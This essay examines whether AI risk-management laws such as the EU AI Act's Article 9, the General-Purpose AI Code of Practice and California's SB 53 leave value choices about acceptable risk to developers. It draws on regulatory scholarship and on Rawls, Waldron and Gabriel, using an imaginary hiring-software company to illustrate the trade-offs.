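# Do mandated risk-management processes let AI developers choose the values?

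## What risk-management rules require and where value choices arise

Risk-management rules for artificial intelligence are laws and codes that require AI developers to look for the harms their systems could cause, reduce them, and document the work. The European Union and California have adopted such rules since 2024. They are a form of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to plan for, assess and control its own risks without prescribing the product's design or the result it must achieve.

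Critics argue that a law hands moral and political choices to private companies if it mandates a risk-management process without setting how much risk is acceptable or how to weigh competing values. Defenders reply that regulating the process is the right democratic response when citizens reasonably disagree about values. The value choices in dispute are decisions that facts alone cannot settle, such as which harms count, how to weigh them and how much risk to accept.

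Most of the argument turns on three legal instruments.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk-management process for it. The Act uses "provider" to mean whoever develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it serves an area the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit, or forms part of certain regulated products. The remaining risk must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

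The European Commission released the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act's duties on general-purpose models, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET. Companies that sign its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commit to writing their own tests for whether a model's systemic risk (a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) is acceptable, and to going ahead with the model only if it is.

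California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The enacted text requires the largest developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and what they do about them (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

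### Three ways to regulate

A legislature that wants safer products can prescribe the design, prescribe the result, or require a management process. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 study of safety rules for hazardous industries, gives examples of all three. A design rule might require a hazard warning sign in certain colours, or a particular type of valve. A result rule might require a building's owner to show that everyone inside can get out within a set time, but let the owner choose how to achieve that, such as by widening the stairs or adding doors. Under a management rule, the same owner would have to analyse the threats to the building, write a safety programme, carry it out and revise it regularly.

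These rules differ in who decides how safe is safe enough. A regulator that requires a particular valve has already decided how much protection is worth its price, and one that sets an evacuation time has decided how long people may remain in danger. Management rules need not set any such limit. They do not require firms to adopt particular safeguards "or even to achieve specific limits on risk levels", as the National Academies point out. A firm that has followed every step still has to decide whether the remaining danger is small enough.

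Management rules can still be strict. A firm cannot substitute another activity for the required analysis, and the rule may specify training, written procedures, audits and periodic review in some detail. The National Academies also describe another type of rule, a general duty to avoid the harm itself, with penalties or liability if it happens. American employers, for instance, must keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury.

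Statutes combine different types of rule. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), favour management-based rules because AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed ones. They note that the AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring by governments, and imposes management duties on many uses that it permits but classes as risky. When a legislature bans a practice, it makes the value choice itself by deciding that no amount of the practice is acceptable.

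Rules that require a result are hard to write for AI because someone must state the result in a form an inspector can check. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese asks, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?" Voluntary standards that call for "fair" or "safe" algorithms do not specify how fair or safe the algorithms must be. A regulator can issue a management rule without deciding this, but the firm must decide before it can release anything.

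### The risk-management cycle

Laws and standards divide risk management into different steps. Coglianese and Crum describe a loop of planning, doing, checking and acting, while the Code has a four-step process that starts again whenever the risk proves unacceptable. In full, the cycle has six steps: identify the harms, estimate their probability and severity, compare the estimates with acceptance criteria, apply safeguards, judge what remains, and monitor the product in use. Much of this is ordinary measurement, which a firm can get wrong, but each step also includes at least one choice that measurement can't settle. The example here is an imaginary company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

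To identify harms, the company lists what could go wrong. The software might reject qualified people, put older applicants at a disadvantage, leak CVs, lead employers to hire badly, or discourage some people from applying. The company makes a value choice when it decides which harms, and harms to whom, belong on the list. Anything left off is unlikely to be measured later.

The list of risks can become a political dispute, as it has in the United States. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary guide called the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In July 2025 the White House directed NIST to revise it and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Researchers can measure how often AI systems produce misinformation, but whether a risk framework should cover misinformation is a value choice.

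**Estimating probability and severity.** The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the two. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected harm = probability × severity

If a firm measures risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by the number of deaths it would cause, a one-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths equals the certainty of one death, since the expected toll of each is one. Many people would consider the first worse, because a disaster on that scale does harm beyond the individual deaths. Others would give each death the same weight, however many people die at once. A firm that multiplies adopts the second view, perhaps without noticing.

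The choice of risk measure matters just as much. Suppose a pollutant gives each person exposed to it a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. The expected number of cases is 0.005 among 5,000 people and 50 among 50 million. Someone concerned with the risk to each individual would set the same limit for both groups, while someone concerned with the number of cases would set a stricter limit for the larger group. Billarand (2022), in workshop slides on tolerable risk, cites the US Environmental Protection Agency as setting different limits for the same carcinogen depending on how many people are exposed.

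The hiring company meets a version of this problem. Say 1,000 qualified people apply, 100 of them over 55. Version A of the software wrongly rejects 5% of every group, which makes 50 people. Version B wrongly rejects 3% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones, or 27 and 10 people, 37 in all. Version B makes fewer mistakes and spreads them less evenly. The company can know all of these figures exactly and still not know which version carries the lower risk, because that depends on how much weight it gives to equal treatment. (Discrimination law may rule out one of the versions, in which case a legislature has made part of the choice.)

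The format of a risk estimate can affect whether a firm states its value judgments. The Code accepts a verbal score such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. To express an injury in euros, a firm has to put a price on it. Giving the injury a verbal score involves a similar judgment about how bad it is, but the firm leaves that judgment unstated.

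**Comparing with acceptance criteria.** Risk acceptance criteria are tests, set in advance, that a developer uses to decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable. The hiring company might require that no age group's wrongful-rejection rate be more than a fifth higher than any other's. Setting the limit at a fifth, rather than a tenth or a half, is a value choice.

The standard engineering term for the idea behind such tests is *tolerable risk*. Electropedia (2013), an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as risk that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". Billarand's slides add other considerations, including cost-effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and note that this balance is not a single value. NIST's AI framework instead defines risk tolerance as the readiness of the organisation, or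 of another party involved with the AI system, to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Nothing in either definition ensures that an organisation's risk tolerance will match society's values, and a firm that sincerely wants to apply those values has nowhere to look them up.

Safeguards cost money and often make a system less useful, and these burdens don't always fall on the people protected. For example, human review of every rejection benefits job applicants, but employers pay for it. Safeguards on general-purpose models can also burden third parties. The Code's example is the difficulty of reducing the risk of biological misuse without unduly reducing a model's value for biomedical work. Someone has to decide how much help to withhold from legitimate researchers to keep it from a would-be attacker.

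Someone also has to decide when a risk has been reduced enough. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's concept of acceptable residual risk with an older test from safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that test, roughly, a firm keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Engineers can estimate the size and cost of a reduction, but deciding what it is worth is a value choice.

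Residual risk is the risk left after the developer has applied its safeguards. Article 9 requires a judgment on the residual risk from each hazard and on the overall residual risk of the system. The overall judgment is much harder because it combines unlike harms. With hiring software, for example, the developer has to weigh leaked CVs against wrongful rejections. It can do this without deciding exactly how many leaks are as bad as one wrongful rejection, but if it releases the product, it has still treated the total risk as acceptable. It must also decide whether benefits count, so that software that finds good candidates human recruiters overlook may carry more residual risk than software that doesn't.

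**Monitoring.** After release, the company gathers evidence and decides when to reopen its earlier conclusions. Part of the choice is whom to listen to. The Code's examples of monitoring include feedback from end users and regular dialogue with affected stakeholders. In hiring, the end user is the employer, while the affected stakeholders include rejected applicants, who may never learn that the software exists. A company that surveys only its customers will hear about bad hires but very little about unfair rejections. The company must also decide how much evidence of harm would justify withdrawing the product. Acting on thin evidence will sometimes remove a useful product unnecessarily, while waiting for strong evidence lets more people come to harm in the meantime.

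### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI rules often run together three questions that can have different answers, and that different people may answer.

One value choice is which harms a developer must consider. Legislatures can settle much of this in the text of a law, and to some extent they have. Article 9 of the EU AI Act names health, safety and fundamental rights. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it limits to certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

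A law can list the harms to assess without setting how much risk is acceptable, so a long list does not show that the legislature has kept control of the acceptable level of risk. Similarly, a company that sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk may not have chosen which catastrophes to assess.

The remaining question is how a model treats contested questions, offence, autonomy and honesty in ordinary use. A chatbot may give its own view on abortion or decline to. It may write a crude joke about a religion, help an adult plan a dangerous climb, or tell an amateur novelist that the manuscript is dull. Hardly any of this would register in an assessment of catastrophic risk, yet it is the part of a developer's values that most users encounter. The Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a specification of the principles the model is intended to follow, how it should rank different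 principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. This requirement makes developers disclose their principles but does not prescribe them.

Some questions of everyday values are also questions of risk. For example, how a chatbot responds to a user who asks for instructions on self-harm reflects its values and also affects the user's health. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulation might conceivably require the model to provide information about a crisis line in that case. This would be a design rule within a management-based system, and the regulator would make the value choice on that one point.

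## The argument that process rules delegate value choices to firms

Critics of management-based rules for AI object to who makes the value choices in the risk-management cycle. They have few objections to the steps themselves. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Managing an AI system's risks involves value choices.
2. Laws that mandate risk management do not settle those choices.
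3. The developer therefore settles them.
4. Value choices that affect the public in this way need democratic authority.
5. Developers do not have it.

Therefore, such laws leave public value choices to private companies that have no authority to make them.

A regulator, a standards body or a court might fill a gap in the law, so the gap alone does not show that the developer fills it. The claim that value choices need democratic authority is about political legitimacy, and evidence about AI law cannot prove it. Critics would object even if a company picked exactly the level of risk that voters would have picked, because the voters had no say in the choice.

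### Normative ambiguity

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024), an interdisciplinary analysis of the EU AI Act, gives the most detailed version of the argument. Its central idea is normative ambiguity, in which people assessing a risk may agree on every fact but lack shared criteria because they disagree about which values, concepts and priorities should govern the assessment. Regulators of workplace chemicals can at least consult data on the dose at which a substance starts to do damage. Developers can use research into the causes of algorithmic discrimination to reduce it, but not to determine how much of it is acceptable.

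(An earlier preprint by Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, deals with the Commission's 2021 proposal, under which every system on the high-risk list was high-risk. The adopted Act lets the provider of a listed system conclude that it poses no significant risk and so avoid the high-risk duties. The published article therefore has one more private choice to criticise.)

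Orwat and colleagues work through four examples.

German constitutional lawyers interpret human dignity using an "object formula", which forbids treating a person as a mere object for achieving other people's goals. Automated scoring rates a person by patterns in data about other people and usually ignores the particulars of the case. Relying on it trades some recognition of the individual for efficiency. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring on grounds of dignity but permits many other kinds of scoring. According to Orwat and colleagues, nobody has yet developed the object formula into criteria precise enough for a risk assessment, so providers have no test for which scoring is legitimate.

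Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has developed a right to informational self-determination in a series of judgments since 1983. On one reading, the right gives people control over their data through consent, correction and deletion. On another, it protects their freedom to develop an identity and speak their minds without worrying about what others might infer from data processing they can't see. A developer who adopts the first reading will look for missing consent, while one who adopts the second will also look for users who censor themselves. Common technical measures of privacy are narrower than either reading. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the results of an analysis. A product could do well on that measure and still profile its users in ways the constitutional right is meant to prevent.

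**Fairness.** Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, which can conflict. Suppose the imaginary hiring company receives 1,000 applications from younger people, 500 of them qualified, and 1,000 from older people, 300 of them qualified. Its software wrongly rejects 5% of the qualified applicants in each group and correctly rejects everyone who is unqualified, so it passes 475 younger applicants and 285 older ones. The software satisfies equal opportunity, a metric that compares how qualified people in each group fare, but not demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that passes. That share is 47.5% for the younger group and only 28.5% for the older. To equalise the shares, the company would have to reject more qualified younger people, pass some unqualified older people, or both.

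The right balance of errors also varies by field. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease than about a false alarm, while in criminal law it is usually worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. All these metrics also rest on the assumption that it is legitimate to sort people by group patterns. In a case about automated lending, Finland's discrimination tribunal criticised the use of statistics about other people to judge one applicant's creditworthiness, an objection that better metrics would not have resolved.

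**The common good** is the vaguest of the four. Orwat and colleagues include harms that no individual complaint would capture, such as people withdrawing from digital services because they cannot tell how they are being judged, or personalised services displacing ones based on solidarity. They also include who gains from automation and who bears its risks. They doubt that the Act protects the common good at all, and think a provider assessing its own product is unlikely to consider such effects.

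Even the estimate of probability leaves room for choice, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The answer depends on the event in question. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of harming the user in any given conversation, and holds ten million conversations a year. The probability of harm per conversation is 0.000001. The probability of at least one harm during the year, if the conversations are independent, is

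1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

A developer could report either figure truthfully.

Rare harms raise a related problem. If 1,000 tests produce no harmful output, the observed rate is zero, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about three in 1,000. A provider that relies on observed frequencies alone has a reason to collect little data, because a harm it never observes counts as zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. This technical remedy is only partial, because how far to err on the side of caution is still a value choice. More caution shifts the burden of errors from the people exposed to the risk to the provider.

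### Who makes each choice under the AI Act

Orwat and colleagues consider the most critical choices to be selecting the concepts that define a risk, combining and quantifying risks, balancing conflicting values, setting acceptable levels of risk, and writing technical standards. They also include the decision to regulate by level of risk at all. The Commission, a public body, made that value choice when it rejected a rights-based alternative because of the cost to regulators and firms, even though it judged the alternative more effective for enforcing fundamental-rights law. The table combines Orwat and colleagues' analysis with Gasiola and colleagues' account of how the Act classifies systems.

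| Value choice | Who makes it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Whether duties depend on the level of risk | The EU legislature, on the Commission's proposal |
| Which practices to ban | The EU legislature |
| Which uses are high-risk | The EU legislature, and the Commission when it updates the list; the provider, when it decides that its listed system poses no significant risk |
| What a right means for a given system, and which metric represents it | Standards bodies, or the provider where standards leave the matter open |
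| How to balance conflicting values | Standards bodies in part; otherwise providers and the organisations that use their systems |
| How much residual risk to accept | The provider, within any limits that standards or Commission specifications set |
| When to correct or withdraw a system | The provider, and national authorities if they intervene |

Public bodies make the choices at the top of the table, and private ones make most of those further down. Even on the critics' own account, then, the firm doesn't settle everything. Some choices may go to the private bodies that write harmonised standards. Following these technical standards gives a presumption of legal compliance once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal. Critics don't regard this as much of an improvement, because standards bodies often work less openly than legislatures and well-resourced companies find it easier to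 take part. Orwat and colleagues, citing Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, add that standards bodies have little experience of interpreting fundamental rights. If a standard specifies only procedures and documents, the substantive choice goes back to the provider.

Orwat and colleagues expect providers to make these choices differently from courts. A court deciding whether a restriction on a right is proportionate asks whether the restriction serves a legitimate public aim, whether it is necessary, and whether a less intrusive measure would do. A provider, they argue, will weigh the right against its own profits. The provider will also tend to improve a system until the risk reaches a level it has chosen as acceptable, and is unlikely to ask whether anyone should use such a system at all. Two providers may protect the same right to different degrees, although everyone holds that right equally.

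These are predictions based on incentives. Orwat and colleagues show who has the opportunity to make a choice, but they did not study how any company decides, and the Act's high-risk duties had not begun to apply when they wrote.

Other critics put more weight on the people exposed to the risk. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, questions whether providers should judge risks acceptable when the people who would be harmed might judge them very differently. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion on AI in the legal sector, draws on Orwat and colleagues to warn that a company may avoid difficult value questions without realizing it.

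### Bamberger's comparison with government agencies

Long before there were AI statutes, Kenneth Bamberger's *Regulation as Delegation* (2006) described a similar pattern in rules on finance, data protection and domestic security. In American administrative law, Congress often sets a broad goal in a vague statute and leaves an agency with more time and expertise to work out what the goal requires in practice. Bamberger argued that agencies were now passing the same kind of work on to the firms they regulated.

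One of his examples is a 2003 Securities and Exchange Commission rule on investment advisers who vote their clients' shares. The rule required them to adopt procedures "reasonably designed" to ensure that they voted in the clients' best interest. The Commission refused even to list approved procedures because advisers varied too much for one set to fit them all, so each adviser had to work out what the clients' best interest required. A provider deciding whether a residual risk is "acceptable" under Article 9 is in much the same position.

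An agency that fills in an open legal term usually has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. It must explain its decision in light of the contrary evidence and the alternatives, and a court can strike the rule down as arbitrary. Bamberger groups these duties under the values of rationality, responsiveness to public norms, and reviewability. A firm that fills in the same term generally has none of these duties, and unlike an agency, it profits directly from some of the possible answers. American courts have long worried about this conflict of interest. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court objected to giving regulatory power to private parties who might use it for their own benefit.

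Bamberger argues that heavier penalties would not solve the problem. Penalties work best when an inspector can compare what a firm did with what the rule required, and an open-ended rule gives the inspector little to compare against. The firm also holds most of the relevant information. Even an honest firm may fail, because the routines companies develop to filter information efficiently can also filter out unfamiliar dangers. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had two Nobel-winning economists among its leaders and strong financial reasons to measure its risks correctly, yet it underestimated them badly.

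Bamberger wanted firms to keep making these decisions but be more accountable for them. Firms often know far more than any agency about their own risks, and uniform rules can miss the risks that matter. In his view, a legislature could answer much of the criticism by requiring firms to give reasons, hear outside views and submit to meaningful review, without setting any risk thresholds.

The AI Act gives providers some of the duties that an agency would have. They must document their risk assessments and tell deployers, the organisations that use their systems, about residual risks. National authorities can investigate. Consultation is the duty most clearly missing. According to Orwat and colleagues, the Act does not expressly give affected people a right to be consulted.

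### Does a law that leaves a choice open hand it over?

The comparison with agencies has a weakness. An agency has no power to make rules until a legislature grants it, but a software company could already sell hiring tools, and decide how safe to make them, before the AI Act existed. Article 9 restricted that freedom by adding duties. Where the law doesn't mention a choice that firms already had, the legislature has not given them that choice. The word "delegation" is therefore misleading, because it describes a partial restriction as a grant of power.

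The stronger of the critics' two replies is that the Act also restricts what other democratic bodies can do. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) argues that the Act's duties on providers set both the minimum and the maximum that can be required of them. A national parliament that thinks providers accept too much risk now has very little room to demand more, whereas before the Act it could have legislated. The Act therefore gives providers' choices some protection from national politics, which changes who can decide even where the Act does not specify the answer.

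That protection has limits. Gill-Pedro himself argues that a public authority can refuse to use a system or assess its effects on rights more thoroughly than the Act requires. The Act also allows national laws that better protect workers when employers use AI. A country may therefore be able to limit how employers use hiring software even if it cannot require the developer to build it differently.

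The other reply drops the idea of a transfer. Orwat and colleagues start from the premise that protecting fundamental rights is primarily the state's duty, so a state that leaves a rights question to a company fails in that duty, whoever had the choice before. This avoids the objection but changes the charge to one that the law does too little, which would apply even more strongly if there were no law. That is a reason to add substantive limits to the Act, not to prefer having no process rules.

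The objection is therefore strong against a statute that adds duties and leaves other lawmakers free to add more, but weaker against one that adds duties and stops other lawmakers from adding more.

### Is the firm's choice final?

A provider decides first, but a national market surveillance authority (the regulator that checks products already on sale) can evaluate its system, order changes or have it withdrawn. Orwat and colleagues acknowledge this and complain that it creates legal uncertainty for providers. That complaint is in tension with their main one, because the more likely an authority is to overrule the provider, the less final the provider's decision is. Both complaints could still hold if authorities intervene rarely and unpredictably.

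Critics expect authorities to find it difficult to intervene. If a provider has followed a harmonised standard, the authority has to overcome the presumption that the system complies. The provider can also challenge an order in court by invoking the free movement of goods and services and its freedom to conduct a business. Gill-Pedro thinks the EU's Court of Justice will probably treat the power to intervene as an exception to free movement, read it narrowly, and make the authority prove that its order was necessary. He presents this as a forecast based on earlier cases, and the relevant provisions were not yet in force when he wrote.

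Another difficulty is that most member states have yet to set up the bodies that would use the Act's formal powers of correction, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes that rates the powers themselves as adequate. Courts can step in only when somebody sues, and a rejected applicant who has never heard of the hiring software will not sue over it.

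An authority that does open a case still needs a standard for judging the provider's decision, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Without such a definition, the authority must either accept the provider's judgment or substitute its own. If it substitutes its own, a public body has made the value choice, which meets part of the critics' concern, but the legislature still hasn't made it.

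### Does existing law already settle the content?

Some of these questions already have legal answers. For instance, equality law may rule out hiring software that rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that lawyers can interpret "acceptable residual risk" through established principles, including proportionality and precaution (acting against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive). On that view, a provider must justify its judgment by existing legal tests rather than its own.

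Gasiola and colleagues also find guidance in the Act itself. Its bans suggest that severity comes before probability. For example, the Act generally prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places because it interferes so seriously with rights, and the ban does not depend on how likely harm is. A provider that multiplied probability by severity, and so dismissed a grave but unlikely violation as a small risk, would depart from that approach. Court judgments offer further guidance. An EU court has ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it unlawfully transferred outside the Union. Cases in which judges prefer one right to another also show something of how they rank the interests involved.

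Orwat and colleagues accept that decades of case law have made fundamental rights considerably more concrete, but they argue that judges decide individual disputes after the event, on particular facts, while a developer needs a general rule before release. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, for instance, leaves much to a judge's assessment of the context. EU data-protection law is itself a compromise between rights and business interests, so it is not a neutral guide to what the rights require. Ranking interests doesn't set a threshold either. A provider who knows that privacy outweighed commercial freedom in one case still doesn't know how small a chance of a privacy breach is acceptable.

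Existing law therefore narrows the choice but does not remove it. Even if the hiring company treats every age group alike, equality law does not determine whether wrongly rejecting 5% of all qualified applicants is acceptable. The Commission has not filled this gap. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in either its original impact assessment or its later guidelines. An earlier version of the Act would have required providers to reduce residual risk "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this test would be unworkable if read narrowly.

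### Which choices need democratic authority?

Companies routinely make value choices without a public vote. A newspaper decides which stories matter, and a carmaker decides how much to spend on safety beyond the legal minimum. Critics therefore need to explain why an AI developer's choices are different. Orwat and colleagues point to the effect on fundamental rights and to scale, since even a small error rate can harm many people when one system judges a whole population. They add that the people affected may have no alternative, as with public services or concentrated markets.

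These reasons apply well to software that decides who receives welfare benefits. They apply less clearly to everyday values, such as whether a chatbot will joke about religion. A user who dislikes how one chatbot answers can often switch to another, and no one has an obvious right to a particular style of answer. The most popular chatbots do, however, operate at a large scale.

Black and Baldwin, cited in Fry's *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), include deciding how much risk is acceptable among the regulator's essential tasks in any risk-based system. By that standard, Article 9 gives part of the regulator's job to the provider.

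Defenders can answer that the authority comes from the legislature. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that the AI Act has the strongest democratic authorisation of any regime it examined, since it passed through the European Parliament after extensive public consultation. If elected representatives decided that providers should judge residual risk, providers arguably do so with democratic permission. But the study still rates the Act's legitimacy as strained and notes that the Act relies heavily on providers to assess themselves. Parliament approved the procedure before companies had chosen their thresholds under it, and voters who think a threshold is too lax cannot vote out the company that set it.

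Legislatures seldom see in advance the thresholds that government agencies set, either. But an agency has to publish its reasons and answer objections, and a new government can usually change the agency's leadership or policy.

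## The argument that process rules suit a society that disagrees about values

Defenders of process rules can agree with critics that managing risk involves value choices and that these laws leave many of them open, but they deny that this is a fault. If citizens reasonably disagree about fairness, or about how much danger a useful product is worth, a legislature that writes one answer into law imposes it on everyone who rejects it. They argue that the legislature would do better to require a careful process that outsiders can inspect, and to leave the answers open.

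This defence combines a philosophical argument about disagreement over values with a practical one about what regulators can know. Both have merit, but they don't justify giving companies as much discretion as defenders sometimes suppose.

### Why disagreement about values lasts

The philosophical argument begins with John Rawls, who used the term "reasonable pluralism" for lasting disagreement about values among people who reason well and in good faith. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) describes it as the normal result of free institutions. People who can think, worship and argue as they like arrive at conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes that Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) treats this disagreement as effectively permanent.

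Rawls argued that people can disagree about values without being ignorant, dishonest or selfish, because of what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complicated and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently, and most concepts become vague in hard cases. People's experiences affect how they judge both facts and values. Many questions have good reasons on each side, and no society has room for every value.

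The imaginary hiring company's choice between equal error rates and fewer errors overall is an example. Someone who spent a year looking for work at 58 may find a higher error rate for older applicants intolerable, while someone else may think that reducing the total number of errors matters most. They could agree on every figure and still disagree, even after a long argument, about what the company should choose.

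*Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* summarises Rawls's view that the state could unite a society around one comprehensive doctrine (roughly, a full account of what is true and good in life) only by suppressing the reasonable alternatives. Rawls therefore asked officials and citizens to justify their use of power with reasons that others, as free and equal citizens, might reasonably accept, a practice he called public reason. Under this standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, a rule may be legitimate even if some people never agreed to it, but its supporters cannot justify it merely by insisting that it is correct.

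Defenders of process rules can adopt Rawls's premise that citizens disagree about values, but their conclusion is harder to draw from his theory. Rawls thought the state could enforce more than procedure despite this disagreement. The liberal views of justice he had in mind contain substantive principles, including a list of basic rights and a special priority for them. He applied public reason mainly to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and thought legislators could vote according to their wider moral views on other questions. A legal limit on wrongful rejections would not require anyone to adopt a comprehensive doctrine. Rawls's theory allows a parliament to set such a limit and gives it no general reason to leave the matter to providers.

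### Waldron on who should decide

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, puts much more weight on procedure. In *The core of the case against judicial review* (2006), he extends the burdens of judgment to rights, which Rawls hesitated to do. Two people can both care deeply about free speech and still disagree about whether the law may restrict racist hate speech. A bill of rights is relevant to their dispute but doesn't resolve it. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires providers to consider fundamental rights but cannot make people agree on what those rights imply for a scoring system.

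Many disagreements can go unresolved. Nobody needs an official position on the meaning of *Hamlet*, to take one of Waldron's examples, but people often need a common basis for action on questions of rights. When they disagree about rights, they need a way of deciding that both sides can recognise as legitimate, whichever side wins. The rule that a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights doesn't provide one, because people disagree about which decisions violate rights.

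Waldron separates two kinds of reason for preferring a decision procedure. Outcome-related reasons concern how likely the procedure is to reach the right answer, while process-related reasons concern who is entitled to decide. A passenger on a bus may have better judgment than a parent about whether to discipline the parent's child, but the parent is still entitled to decide. In politics, the main process-related reason is that people who must live under a decision have a claim to an equal say in it.

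The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that people disagree about procedures too, so they would need a further procedure to choose between procedures, and so on without end. Waldron replies that a society has to design some way of deciding, whether or not everyone agrees on it, so it has to ask which way is fair. That answer seems right, but it means that defenders of a risk-management process have to argue that it is a fair way to decide and cannot present it as neutral.

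Waldron's own argument makes that difficult. He opposes letting courts overrule legislatures on questions of rights if the legislature works reasonably well and the society takes rights seriously. A company is no more elected than a court, and it has a financial stake in the answer, whereas judges are independent and hear both sides. Waldron does not discuss companies, but his process-related reasons seem to count more heavily against giving a company the last word than against giving it to a judge.

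Another part of Waldron's essay helps defenders more. Legislators cannot always foresee which rights a law will affect, so he sees value in a mechanism that draws attention to such problems as they arise. British courts, for example, can declare that a statute raises an important question of rights without settling the question themselves. Risk management could work similarly. If the hiring company discovered that its software rejected older applicants more often, it would report this, and a public body would decide what to do.

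### Gabriel on pluralism and AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles for people who will continue to disagree, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. Building a powerful technology around a single doctrine would impose it on people who reject it, and could become a form of domination.

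Gabriel considers several ways of doing this. One is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already support for different reasons. Almost everyone accepts that people need some protection from violence, but rights against harm leave much undecided, including which goals an AI system should put first. Rights to goods and services would give developers more guidance but have less support around the world.

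Published codes of AI ethics are weak evidence of consensus on values. A review of 84 documents, which Gabriel cites, found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But people who agree on the word "fairness" may disagree about whether it covers only how a system treats people or also who gains and loses from the technology. Companies produced the largest share of the codes, so the codes are a poor basis for claiming agreement among everyone affected.

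Another approach uses Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want it to leave opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. These conclusions could guide a legislature, but they are too general to help a provider decide whether to accept a 5% error rate.

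People can also vote on the principles. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual views into a collective decision, have shown that every rule for doing so violates at least one requirement that seems mild. Gabriel nonetheless thinks that voting and public discussion can add legitimacy, because people have then actually endorsed the principles. He thinks AI that operates on a national or international scale may need such endorsement. His argument supports fair procedures, but it doesn't give developers special authority to choose for everyone else.

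### The argument from what regulators know

Coglianese and Crum arrive at process rules by a different route. Their reasoning runs as follows.

1. AI products vary too much for uniform rules. One tool looks for skin cancer and another recommends films, while a general-purpose model may do almost anything its users think to ask. Systems also differ in their internal structure and training data.
2. They change quickly, as developers alter their models and users find new applications.
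3. A fixed rule works best when the regulated products are reasonably stable and their problems have known causes. AI often meets neither condition.
4. Developers usually know more than regulators about how their own systems work and fail.
5. The law should therefore make developers look for risks and manage them, and have regulators or outside auditors check the work.

They use a ban on racial variables to illustrate the problem. A developer could remove race from its data and still produce a system that discriminates by postcode, which often correlates with race. The ban might even stop the developer from finding and correcting the discrimination. A duty to investigate unfair results would leave the developer free to use whatever method worked.

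The argument depends on supervision. Coglianese and Crum warn that without it, companies may produce the required plans only as a formality. In 2018, a self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a woman crossing a dark street. They suggest that an outside review might have helped to prevent the crash by recommending more testing at night. They also accept that fixed performance tests can work for AI with a narrow job, such as an AI-assisted braking system, which can be given the same test as any other brakes.

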